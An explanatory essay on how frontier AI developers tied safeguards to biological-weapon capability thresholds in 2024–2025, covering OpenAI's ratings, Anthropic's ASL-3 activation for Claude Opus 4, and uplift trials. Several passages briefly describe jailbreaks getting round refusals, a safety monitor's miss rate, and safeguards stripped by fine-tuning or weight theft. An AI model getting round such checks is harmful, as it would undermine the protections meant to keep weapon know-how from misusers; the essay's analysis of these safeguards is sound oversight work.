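# The first activations of capability-triggered safeguards in frontier AI releases, 2024 to 2025

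## How developers tie safeguards to capability thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had applied to any earlier model. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run code, and again in August with GPT-5. Google DeepMind, the maker of Gemini, reported test results that triggered its early warnings, but it did not find that any model had reached the dangerous level. The main worry was that a model might help someone without specialist training make a biological weapon. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had shown that its model could do this. Anthropic called its step a precautionary measure in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), and OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked definitive evidence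 and had chosen a precautionary approach.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer sets in advance and at which stricter safeguards become mandatory. The developer tests its models for that ability and, if the tests find it, adds safeguards or holds the model back. This detect-then-respond approach is the core of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which covers DeepMind's models. Each company sets its own rules and can rewrite them. Anthropic rewrote its policy comprehensively in February 2026, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), and by July the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. The rules in force in mid-2025 governed the first activations.

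### From threat model to release

The cycle begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what route, and what currently stops them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) centres on a non-expert who relies on a model for advice over weeks or months, asking it dozens of questions. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might instead get a good plan from the model quickly and carry it out alone, but it judged this less likely and provisionally left it out of the main analysis. It also acknowledged that nobody can yet give a well-grounded numerical estimate of the risk.

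OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must have a plausible causal path to harm, and the relevant ability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that older tools could not have enabled, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

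Biology fits these conditions unusually well, which largely explains why it came first. The experts Anthropic consulted said the relevant processes require a lot of knowledge and skill, are prone to failure, and often stall at one or more bottleneck steps. Patient advice could plausibly lower those obstacles. Nuclear weapons are different because a builder also needs fissile material and specialised equipment, and much of the know-how is classified. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It therefore put nuclear and radiological dangers in a lower tier, for research. Anthropic left nuclear testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with the company. Chemical weapons ranked lower on severity. OpenAI uses its biological tests as the indicator for both biological and chemical risk. Anthropic explained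 in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4 that it ran no chemical tests because biology had priority.

Cyberattack was the other obvious candidate for triggering the first safeguards. OpenAI and Google both had thresholds for it by early 2025, but Anthropic had promised only ongoing assessment, partly because the same skills help defenders. For weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to keep pace with attacks. The order in which thresholds led to safeguards therefore reflects both a judgement about danger and what companies could measure without a security clearance.

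Developers derive capability thresholds from their threat models. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain, make or deploy such weapons. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is the ability to give a novice meaningful help that lets them create a known biological or chemical threat. Google defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) as levels at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Its first CCL in this area covers models that could substantially increase a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

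The three definitions are worded similarly, and all rely largely on vague terms such as "significantly" and "meaningful". Anthropic narrows its definition somewhat by assuming that attackers have funding and up to a year to work, and it keeps a confidential list of the specific abilities that concern it. Each company also sets a fixed baseline. Anthropic compares a model with the online resources available in 2023, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Google with using no generative AI at all. Because these baselines are fixed, a model can cross the threshold even if it adds nothing to what rival chatbots already offer.

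Developers test for dangerous capabilities with proxies, because testing a threshold directly would mean watching novices build a weapon. The proxies include exams on laboratory technique, multi-step design tasks, interviews by biosecurity experts, and trials of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a planning task with the model than with ordinary internet search. Developers run many of these tests on a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Anthropic's policy requires a full round of testing when a model is notably more capable than the last one tested, meaning either a gain equivalent to four times the training compute or six months of accumulated improvements in prompting and fine-tuning. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset "indicative thresholds" before each covered release, and it can order slower "deep dives"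 such as wet-lab studies by outside groups. It treats the ability it observes in testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google sets an alert threshold far enough below its critical capability level that the alert should trigger if a model might reach that level before the next round of tests.

Each company has its own process for deciding what the results mean. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and must share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, before a release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Google, corporate councils give approval. Outside experts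 may comment at all three companies, but none has a veto.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scoring is partly unfair to a young field, as the paper acknowledges, and it covers what companies wrote rather than what they did. The paper's stronger criticism is that the frameworks leave so much to companies' judgement that an outsider can rarely predict what a company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

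### Safeguards against users and safeguards against thieves

When a developer decides that a model needs more protection, it works on two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards are meant to prevent misuse by people who reach the model through the developer's own service. They include refusal training, monitoring, bans, and classifier guards, which are separate models that read prompts and answers and block a narrow class of dangerous content. Security safeguards are meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, from theft.

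Neither kind of safeguard can replace the other. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on private machines, where no classifier screens the prompts and there is no account to ban. Google notes that someone with the weights may also be able to remove the safeguards trained into them. Securing the weights, however, does not stop a customer who finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to bypass its restrictions.

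The deployment standard for Anthropic's higher tier, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse. To meet it, the company must map the threats, build several layers of defence, let testers attack them, and fix weaknesses quickly. It must also set rules for trusted users who get a less restricted version. Anthropic doubted that any model with public weights could pass such attack tests, because fine-tuning easily removes safeguards.

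The companies' security standards differ more than their thresholds would suggest. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, because the company reasons that further tests should show the model would add little to what such groups can already do. Anthropic also narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it released Claude Opus 4, by excluding all sophisticated insiders. The earlier wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. OpenAI lists practices such as layered defences, strict access limits and independent audits, but does not name the attackers they must stop.

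Google asks for security at roughly the second level of a scale from the research organisation RAND, arguing that the poorly resourced actors in its threat model are unlikely to steal the model's weights. This argument holds for a thief who wants to build a weapon, but it is weaker for a capable thief who publishes the weights. Google itself says a leak could be highly damaging.

Security controls and misuse safeguards can be required at different times. OpenAI requires security controls while it is developing a model with High capability, but requires misuse safeguards only before external release. Google's review applies before "general availability", so restricted releases could come earlier. Anthropic needs to meet only the security standard to continue training.

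The frameworks differ in how much detail they give on what happens when safeguards are late. Anthropic allows interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or substituting a weaker model in one subject. If those fail, it must withdraw the model, and if the failure is in security, it must delete the weights. It must also pause training of any equally capable successor until security meets the required standard. OpenAI may not deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Google's response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold.

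All three developers left room to do less if their competitors do less. Anthropic and OpenAI each reserved the right to lower their requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided they say publicly that they are doing so. Google wrote that its adoption of safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
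|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 2.2, 14 May 2025 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 2.0, 4 February 2025 |
| Biological threshold | CBRN-3: significant help to people with basic technical training in obtaining, making or deploying CBRN weapons | High: meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables a novice to create known biological or chemical threats | CBRN uplift 1: significant help to a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols, with a substantial gain in ability to cause mass casualties |
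| What triggers action | Failure to show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold | A finding, from test results and overall judgement, that the model has reached the threshold | A result at the alert threshold starts a review and a response plan; reaching the CCL brings the full process |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation; the board can reverse | Corporate councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
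| Required for deployment | ASL-3 Deployment Standard: robust to persistent misuse attempts | Misuse safeguards at the High standard before external release | An approved safety case (a reasoned argument that risk is acceptably low) before general availability |
| Required for security | ASL-3 Security Standard: strong protection against most non-state attackers | Security controls at the High standard, from development onwards | Roughly RAND security level 2 |

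### Why uncertainty alone can trigger a safeguard

Of the differences in the table, the one in triggers matters most for understanding the events of 2025. Under Anthropic's policy, a model can stay at ASL-2, the baseline, only if the company makes an affirmative case that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. Otherwise, the policy requires Anthropic to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", even if it has not found the model to be dangerous.

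Anthropic set two cutoffs for Claude Opus 4 on a set of long virology tasks. A score under 50% counted towards ruling the danger out, a score over 80% counted towards ruling it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. For its uplift trial, the company estimated that a 2.8-fold improvement or less kept risk acceptable, while a fivefold improvement would add significant risk. A model whose overall evidence falls between the cutoffs gets the same safeguards as one that is demonstrably dangerous. A high score on one test does not prove that a model has crossed the capability threshold. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of the virology tasks and 0.72 on the other, but Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, since a proxy task only approximates the work of making a weapon.

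The argument for placing the burden of proof this way is that a false all-clear could do more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm blocks some legitimate biology questions and makes the service more expensive to run, but the company can reverse both effects later, while a false all-clear could contribute to an irreversible catastrophe.

An activation is limited evidence of a model's capabilities, because a developer may fail to rule out danger either when the model is strong or when its tests are weak. By May 2025 Anthropic considered one virology exam saturated. Even the previous Claude model had outscored the human experts, so a high score no longer separated one model from the next. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic anticipates "a substantial period" in which it cannot exclude the risk even though its models are not demonstrably close to the threshold. The policy also gives no numerical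 definition of "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a model qualifies.

After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier in the year, Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model, which became Claude Opus 4, under the stronger protections even if it had not yet established a need for them. It wanted to be ready early and to start finding faults. Anthropic accordingly presented the launch as a precaution its policy allows, while the policy requires the upgrade once the company cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Both descriptions fit, but the plan to respond came before the test results, so the case is a less clear example of detection leading to response.

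OpenAI had no equivalent rule. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research, and the company does not have to assume the model has crossed it while the question is open. It does commit to start building safeguards when a model appears likely to cross the threshold. OpenAI therefore chose to treat ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, and its framework would have allowed it to decide otherwise on the same evidence. Google's framework falls between the two. An alert requires Google to assess how close the model is to the CCL and to form a response plan, but the framework does not specify what the plan must contain.

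### Four statuses

A reader of company announcements needs to keep four situations apart, because two of them look identical from the outside.

A developer can judge a model to be below the threshold, meaning that it has tested for the dangerous ability and is satisfied that the model lacks it. Anthropic concluded this about Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model it tested alongside Claude Opus 4.

Google's framework includes alerts, which warn that a model may be near a threshold or may already have reached it. Google deliberately sets the alert line early, so a model can cross it and still be found, on closer study, to be well short of the CCL.

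Under a precautionary designation, a developer treats a model as if it had crossed a capability threshold because the developer cannot rule out that it has. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent both received precautionary designations. A confirmed crossing is the developer's finding that the model has the ability the threshold describes, and neither company made that finding about these two models.

Users encounter the same classifiers and refusals whether the developer applied them as a precaution or after confirming that the model had crossed the capability threshold, so they cannot tell from the safeguards which case applies. The two cases differ in what the developer may do next. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 measures if further study showed that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. Its policy did not require it to settle that question, but did require a follow-up assessment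 to check that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards.

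## Ratings below the trigger, 2024 to April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had so far been confident its models were safe to release because their capabilities were limited. It had been publishing ratings of those capabilities since 2024. The ratings rose from one model to the next, but none reached High, the level at which OpenAI's rules would have restricted a release.

For most of this period, OpenAI rated its models under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The framework covered cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and "model autonomy" (a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself or do AI research on its own). OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. For CBRN, Medium meant the model gave meaningfully better help to experts who wanted to create a known threat. High meant it gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as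 an introductory undergraduate biology course, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI called the boundaries between levels speculative. It promised to rate each model before and after adding safety measures, and to deploy only models that scored Medium or below with those measures in place.

| Model | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
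| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| o1 (December 2024) | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research (February 2025) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| o3 (April 2025) | Below High | Below High (biological and chemical only) | No longer rated | Below High (AI self-improvement only) |

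### How o1 reached Medium in biology

The biology rating rose with o1-preview and o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI (2024) reported the evidence in its o1 system card. In one test, 46 biology experts compared o1's answers to questions about biological threats with human experts' answers. They preferred o1's answers 75% of the time for accuracy and 80% of the time for how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a laboratory. The version they judged had no safety training. Six other biologists worked with o1 for a week, and all of them found it significantly more useful than the internet alone.

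Other results were less worrying. When OpenAI asked o1 to find the mistake in a faulty laboratory protocol, the model scored below the median PhD scientist's 42%. Specialists from Signature Science, a national security contractor, tried 34 scenarios in which o1 might help design a novel chemical or biological weapon. They rated 22 Medium, 12 Low and none High.

OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts to create one, because the work requires hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. It had given the same reason for o1-preview in September, as The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reported. The choice of Medium over High therefore depended entirely on a claim about laboratory skill that OpenAI had not tested directly. According to the essay *OpenAI's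 CBRN tests seem unclear*, the company was still developing a hands-on laboratory test when it released o1-preview.

A High rating would have stopped OpenAI from releasing o1-preview until extra safeguards had brought the risk back down, whereas a Medium rating required no special action, as the same essay pointed out. OpenAI voluntarily acted on the Medium ratings by increasing its monitoring for CBRN and persuasion risks and training the o1 models to reason about its safety policies before answering. But when it removed the terms "low" and "medium" from its framework in 2025, OpenAI said those levels had not been "operationally involved" in its work.

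### The February warning

Deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports, ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated it Medium in all four categories, making it the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in cybersecurity. The card dropped the earlier flat statement that models do not enable non-experts. OpenAI now wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold soon.

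The scores had risen unevenly. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the version of deep research without safety training scored 62%, about 21 points above GPT-4o. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, the tool scored 72% with browsing, compared with 63% for a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile and 80% for the expert consensus. But the released version scored only 28% on the faulty-protocol test. Signature Science's specialists found deep research better than o1 at connecting ideas from separate sources, but none of the 31 novel designs they analysed reached High. After limited use of the tool, a different group of experts thought that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" by it. This is fairly weak reassurance, because the High threshold required only meaningful help.

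The cybersecurity scores were hard to interpret because the model could find solutions online. OpenAI used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. Deep research solved 91% of the college-level puzzles within 12 attempts with browsing and 55% without it, but published solutions accounted for part of the difference. When OpenAI discarded the runs that used them, the success rate per attempt at college level fell from 57% to 39%, and the remaining advantage from browsing was within the margin of error. OpenAI still rated the model Medium because, even without browsing, it had scored nearly three times as high as o1 on the college-level puzzles.

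None of this changed what OpenAI had to do. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) had restated the rule that the company could deploy only models rated Medium or below, and deep research met that rule. OpenAI said it was investing more in safeguards and building harder tests. It also urged others to strengthen physical security around dangerous materials.

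### Whether o3 was below High

OpenAI released o3 in April, the first launch under its revised framework. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the Safety Advisory Group found that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached High in any tracked category. OpenAI repeated its February warning about biology almost word for word.

Test results clearly supported the finding in cybersecurity and AI research. o3 solved 59% of the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges when given 12 attempts at each, but it could not complete either of two simulated network attacks unless testers gave it part of the solution code. It also did poorly on open-ended research tasks.

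The biological evidence was much less clear. Without safety training, o3 and the smaller o4-mini could apparently synthesise information across all five stages of creating a biological threat, though OpenAI noted that this test was close to saturation. Both models beat the average human score of 40% on SecureBio's virology questions, but so did GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low for CBRN, so beating that average could not distinguish a Low model from a higher-rated one. Both outscored the 80th-percentile PhD scientist on tacit knowledge, but not the expert consensus. The faulty-protocol test was the most reassuring, because every version scored below the expert consensus and only o3 with browsing and without safety training beat the median scientist.

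Whether o3 looks safe on these numbers depends on which human score it is compared with, and OpenAI did not explain which comparison corresponded to High. A model can help an undergraduate a great deal without outperforming a consensus of experts. Critics found the rating hardest to reconcile with o3's result on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about problems in virology laboratories. The model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI did not explain why a model that could do this would fail to give a novice meaningful help.

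The rating has a reasonable defence. Ho and Berg (2025) argued in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that a low score on such benchmarks is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is highly ambiguous. Written questions do not test whether someone can perform a delicate procedure by hand, and they barely cover the problem of getting access to a suitable laboratory without attracting attention. Someone who thinks these physical obstacles matter most can accept the virology result and still doubt that o3 would turn a novice into a threat. Ho and Berg thought this view had some force but was probably overstated, since much tacit knowledge can be put into words and many people already have access to laboratories. They also gave the Virology Capabilities Test more weight than the other common benchmarks because it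 was aimed at practical knowledge and was hard, with experts averaging only 22.1% on questions in their own areas even with internet access.

So the tests left open whether o3 was above the threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, that uncertainty left the model below High, whereas under Anthropic's policy it would have counted in favor of stricter safeguards. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, and they judged Anthropic largely justified in activating ASL-3 because nobody could rule out the risk. By that reasoning, o3 would probably have needed stricter safeguards too, although the two companies ran different tests and nobody had put o3 through Anthropic's.

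OpenAI also published less evidence as the question became more pressing. The o1 card listed ten biological and chemical evaluations, the deep research card six, and the o3 card four. Ho and Berg noticed that the biological and chemical section had become much shorter. The evaluations missing from the o3 card included those in which human experts worked with the model. Readers might have learned more about real assistance from these than from another automated exam. The Safety Advisory Group may have seen evidence that OpenAI did not publish, but outsiders could not check.

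Because o3 stayed below High, OpenAI did not have to produce a Safeguards Report, in which it explains why its protections are good enough. It added some protections anyway, including a monitor that uses a reasoning model to block dangerous answers about biology and chemistry. Testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get unsafe answers and flagged 309 conversations. In a simulation, the monitor missed four of them, a detection rate of 98.7%. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulation did not cover attackers who change tactics after being blocked, and said it relied on human monitoring for those. A High rating might have changed o3's misuse safeguards less than the dispute suggests, but it would have required OpenAI to show that they were sufficient and to meet its High standard for security.

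In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company expected some successors of o3 to reach High (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025).

### How OpenAI changed its release rule

OpenAI rewrote its framework on 15 April 2025, before it had rated any model High. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could not deploy a model that still scored High after mitigation. The 2025 version allows it to release a High model once the model's safeguards are sufficient.

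The 2023 rule already allowed OpenAI to release a model with dangerous underlying abilities if safety measures brought its score down to Medium. The new rule changes how the company decides whether those measures have worked. Previously, it was to rerun the same capability tests on the safeguarded model. In its list of changes, OpenAI called that approach flawed and promised to assess each safeguard directly.

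The criticism of the old method was sound, because a model that refuses a plainly worded exam question may still answer someone who tries to get around the refusal. The second score could therefore make a weak safeguard look complete. When OpenAI gave its long questions about biological threats to the released version of deep research, the model refused and scored zero on the steps that involve physical work. Yet outside testers had found ways around some of the same model's refusals in other subjects. OpenAI had not relied on the method for o1, giving it the same rating before and after mitigation "to err on the side of caution".

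But under the old rule, outsiders could look for whether a model had scored Medium. The new rule requires OpenAI's leadership to judge that the remaining risk is small enough. This is a better test of the company's safeguards, though it is harder for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI has applied it honestly.

OpenAI narrowed the definition of High at the same time. Under the 2023 framework, a model could reach High by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat. The 2025 framework limits High to helping novices with known threats. Help with a novel threat counts only toward Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. The change probably did not keep any model OpenAI had already tested from being rated High, since neither o1 nor deep research had reached High in any novel-design scenario.

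OpenAI also changed the list of categories. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked categories to the research categories. It split model autonomy in two, continuing to track AI self-improvement but moving long-range autonomous action and self-replication to research. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, arguing that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address persuasion through its usage policies, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and through investigations of influence operations.

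Persuasion was the first category in which OpenAI rated GPT-4o above Low, but the test results give little support to the suspicion that the company dropped the category to keep it from blocking a release. When people compared the models' arguments with human-written ones, GPT-4o, o1 and deep research all scored at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile, with no sign of clearly superhuman ability. The old definition of High was also nearly impossible to measure, because it required a model to be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI had written in the deep research card, two months before the revision, that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion. Still, after the revision, no finding about persuasion, however strong, could hold back a release under the framework.

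### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 first

Anthropic also changed a commitment before it came due. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. This was meant to ensure that the next set of rules was always ready. A company that waits until it has a dangerous model will be setting the rules under pressure to release it.

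On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused it of abandoning this promise. Lovely (2025) wrote in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the 2023 text required Anthropic, before it trained an ASL-3 model, to define both the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to those thresholds. The policy in force in May 2025 contained high-level thresholds but not the detailed warning tests.

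Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. In October 2024 it had redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards, and it no longer had to define the next level in advance. The company denied that it could change its commitments at any time, citing its amendment procedure, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also noted that it did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. According to its version history, it had added one of these in March 2025, a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

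Anthropic therefore did not break the policy in force when it released Claude Opus 4. One reader of Lovely's article suggested that the company might not have broken even the original promise, since it had never determined that the model had passed the ASL-3 threshold. This defence is rather legalistic, because if a company can apply ASL-3 as a precaution and so postpone the duty to define ASL-4, the promise fails in the very period of uncertainty when preparation would be most useful.

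The better defence of Anthropic is that its first policy contained rules nobody yet knew how to follow. In its review of the first year, Anthropic reported that the policy had required tests to give warning well before a model reached a threshold, even if training scaled up sixfold. Its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to show this, and its techniques could not confidently predict such a margin. Detailed ASL-4 warning tests written in 2023 might well have had the same problem. Anthropic also reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, using the extra time to improve them, and that some evaluations had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability. It later extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible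 rules and better tracking of its own compliance.

That argument justifies rewriting the tests but is a weaker reason for dropping the deadline. Anthropic could have kept its promise to publish ASL-4 evaluations before training an ASL-3 model and decided their content later, once it knew more. Lovely accepted that a company may update its framework on new information, but he objected that withdrawing a commitment differs from clarifying a detail and should be easy to see. Anthropic's main version history did not mention the removal of the ASL-4 promise. A reader could find the change discussed only in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page.

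## The evidence behind ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, May 2025

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to stay at ASL-2, but saw "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. It then decided in advance to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model. Tests on Claude Opus 4 later failed to rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, and Anthropic released it under ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May.

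The early decision probably also shaped the testing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, the company focused on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It did not prioritize ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4, and had little reason to, because the safeguards were already on the way. Anthropic also explained that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold, and it was still evaluating Opus 4 on the day of release. Its conclusion that it "could not rule out" ASL-3 therefore partly reflects unfinished evaluations.

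Anthropic tested versions of both models from several points in training, some with safety training and some without. Its Frontier Red Team reported the scores of every version, and its Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Billy Perrigo (2025) quoted the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Kaplan also said that Anthropic's modelling suggested a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID. Anthropic uses a probabilistic model to translate test scores into real-world risk, but the system card gives no details of it, so outsiders have only the scores to judge by.

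### The acquisition-planning trial

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 participants up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It hired them through Sepal AI and Mercor, which supply contractors for AI work. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and could use its extended reasoning and research tools. Deloitte staff graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial of this sort only for Anthropic.

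The control group scored an average of 25% ± 13%, compared with 42% ± 11% for participants with Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% for those with Opus 4. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each assisted score by the control score, which gave 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Every participant in every group made critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to make the plan fail. Anthropic's follow-up post that September, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), reported that the plans written with Claude contained substantially fewer of these failures.

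Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was below Anthropic's 2.8× limit for acceptable risk and well below the upper threshold, which was 5× or a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result too close to the 2.8× limit to rule out ASL-3.

The arithmetic supports that choice. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8× requires an assisted score of 70%, and the Opus 4 group scored 63%. If the control group had scored 22%, the uplift would have been 2.86×, above the 2.8× threshold. In a control group of ten, one participant scoring 30 points lower could have made that difference.

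Anthropic did not define the ± figures. A rough 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift is about 1.7× to 3.7× if they are standard deviations among participants, and wider if they are standard errors or confidence limits. With the narrower interval, the trial is decent evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but it cannot show whether the uplift was above or below 2.8×.

The grading adds more uncertainty. In February, Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1× for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After Deloitte updated its rubric, the figure for the same model dropped to 1.53×. That drop is roughly twice the gap between Opus 4's uplift and the 2.8× threshold.

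The control group scored 25%, so reaching the upper threshold of 5× would have required a score of 125%. Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked how a group could score that. Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%. If they could not, no model, however dangerous, could have reached 5× in this trial unless the control group had scored 20% or less.

The alternative criterion, a raw uplift of 0.8, does not clearly solve the problem. If it means the plain difference between the two scores, the assisted group would have needed 105%. Ho and Berg suggested that it might instead mean the difference divided by the assisted score. A fivefold gain then gives 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, so the two criteria are equivalent and the required score is again 125%. More charitably, the 0.8 may be carried over from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, for which Anthropic had pre-registered an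 average score of 80% in the assisted group as a sign of ASL-3 ability. That score is achievable, and the Opus 4 group fell 17 points short of it.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, was harsher, calling the trial's thresholds "absurd" in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). The fault did not affect the decision on Opus 4, which depended on the lower threshold, but it means that the trial, as Anthropic described it, may have been unable to confirm that a model had crossed a threshold.

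Both cutoffs came from an analysis of real-world uplift, but the trial measured only written plans. Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker proxy because it leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence, and described keeping similar cutoffs as the conservative choice. The choice is conservative if a model helps more with planning than with practical work. A two-day writing exercise could miss most of the uplift from a model that mainly helped troubleshoot failed laboratory work over several months.

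### The other biological tests

The remaining results point in different directions, and several of the lines that Anthropic drew are hard to interpret.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition-planning trial | 2.8× or less is acceptable; 5× or more adds significant risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
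| Long-form virology, task 2 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | Beat experts on 17 | Beat experts on 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| LAB-Bench, four tests of laboratory-related skills | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Near human level on three |
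| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Full success for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |

The most worrying results came from the long-form virology tasks, in which an AI agent works through a multi-step process covering both design and laboratory protocols. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped to build the tasks. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in threshold on one task and between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on the other. It improved on earlier models mainly in design rather than laboratory protocols, which is somewhat reassuring if practical skill is the main obstacle. Anthropic allowed five attempts at each task, which is a reasonable way to estimate the model's maximum capability, but a novice may not recognise which of five answers is correct.

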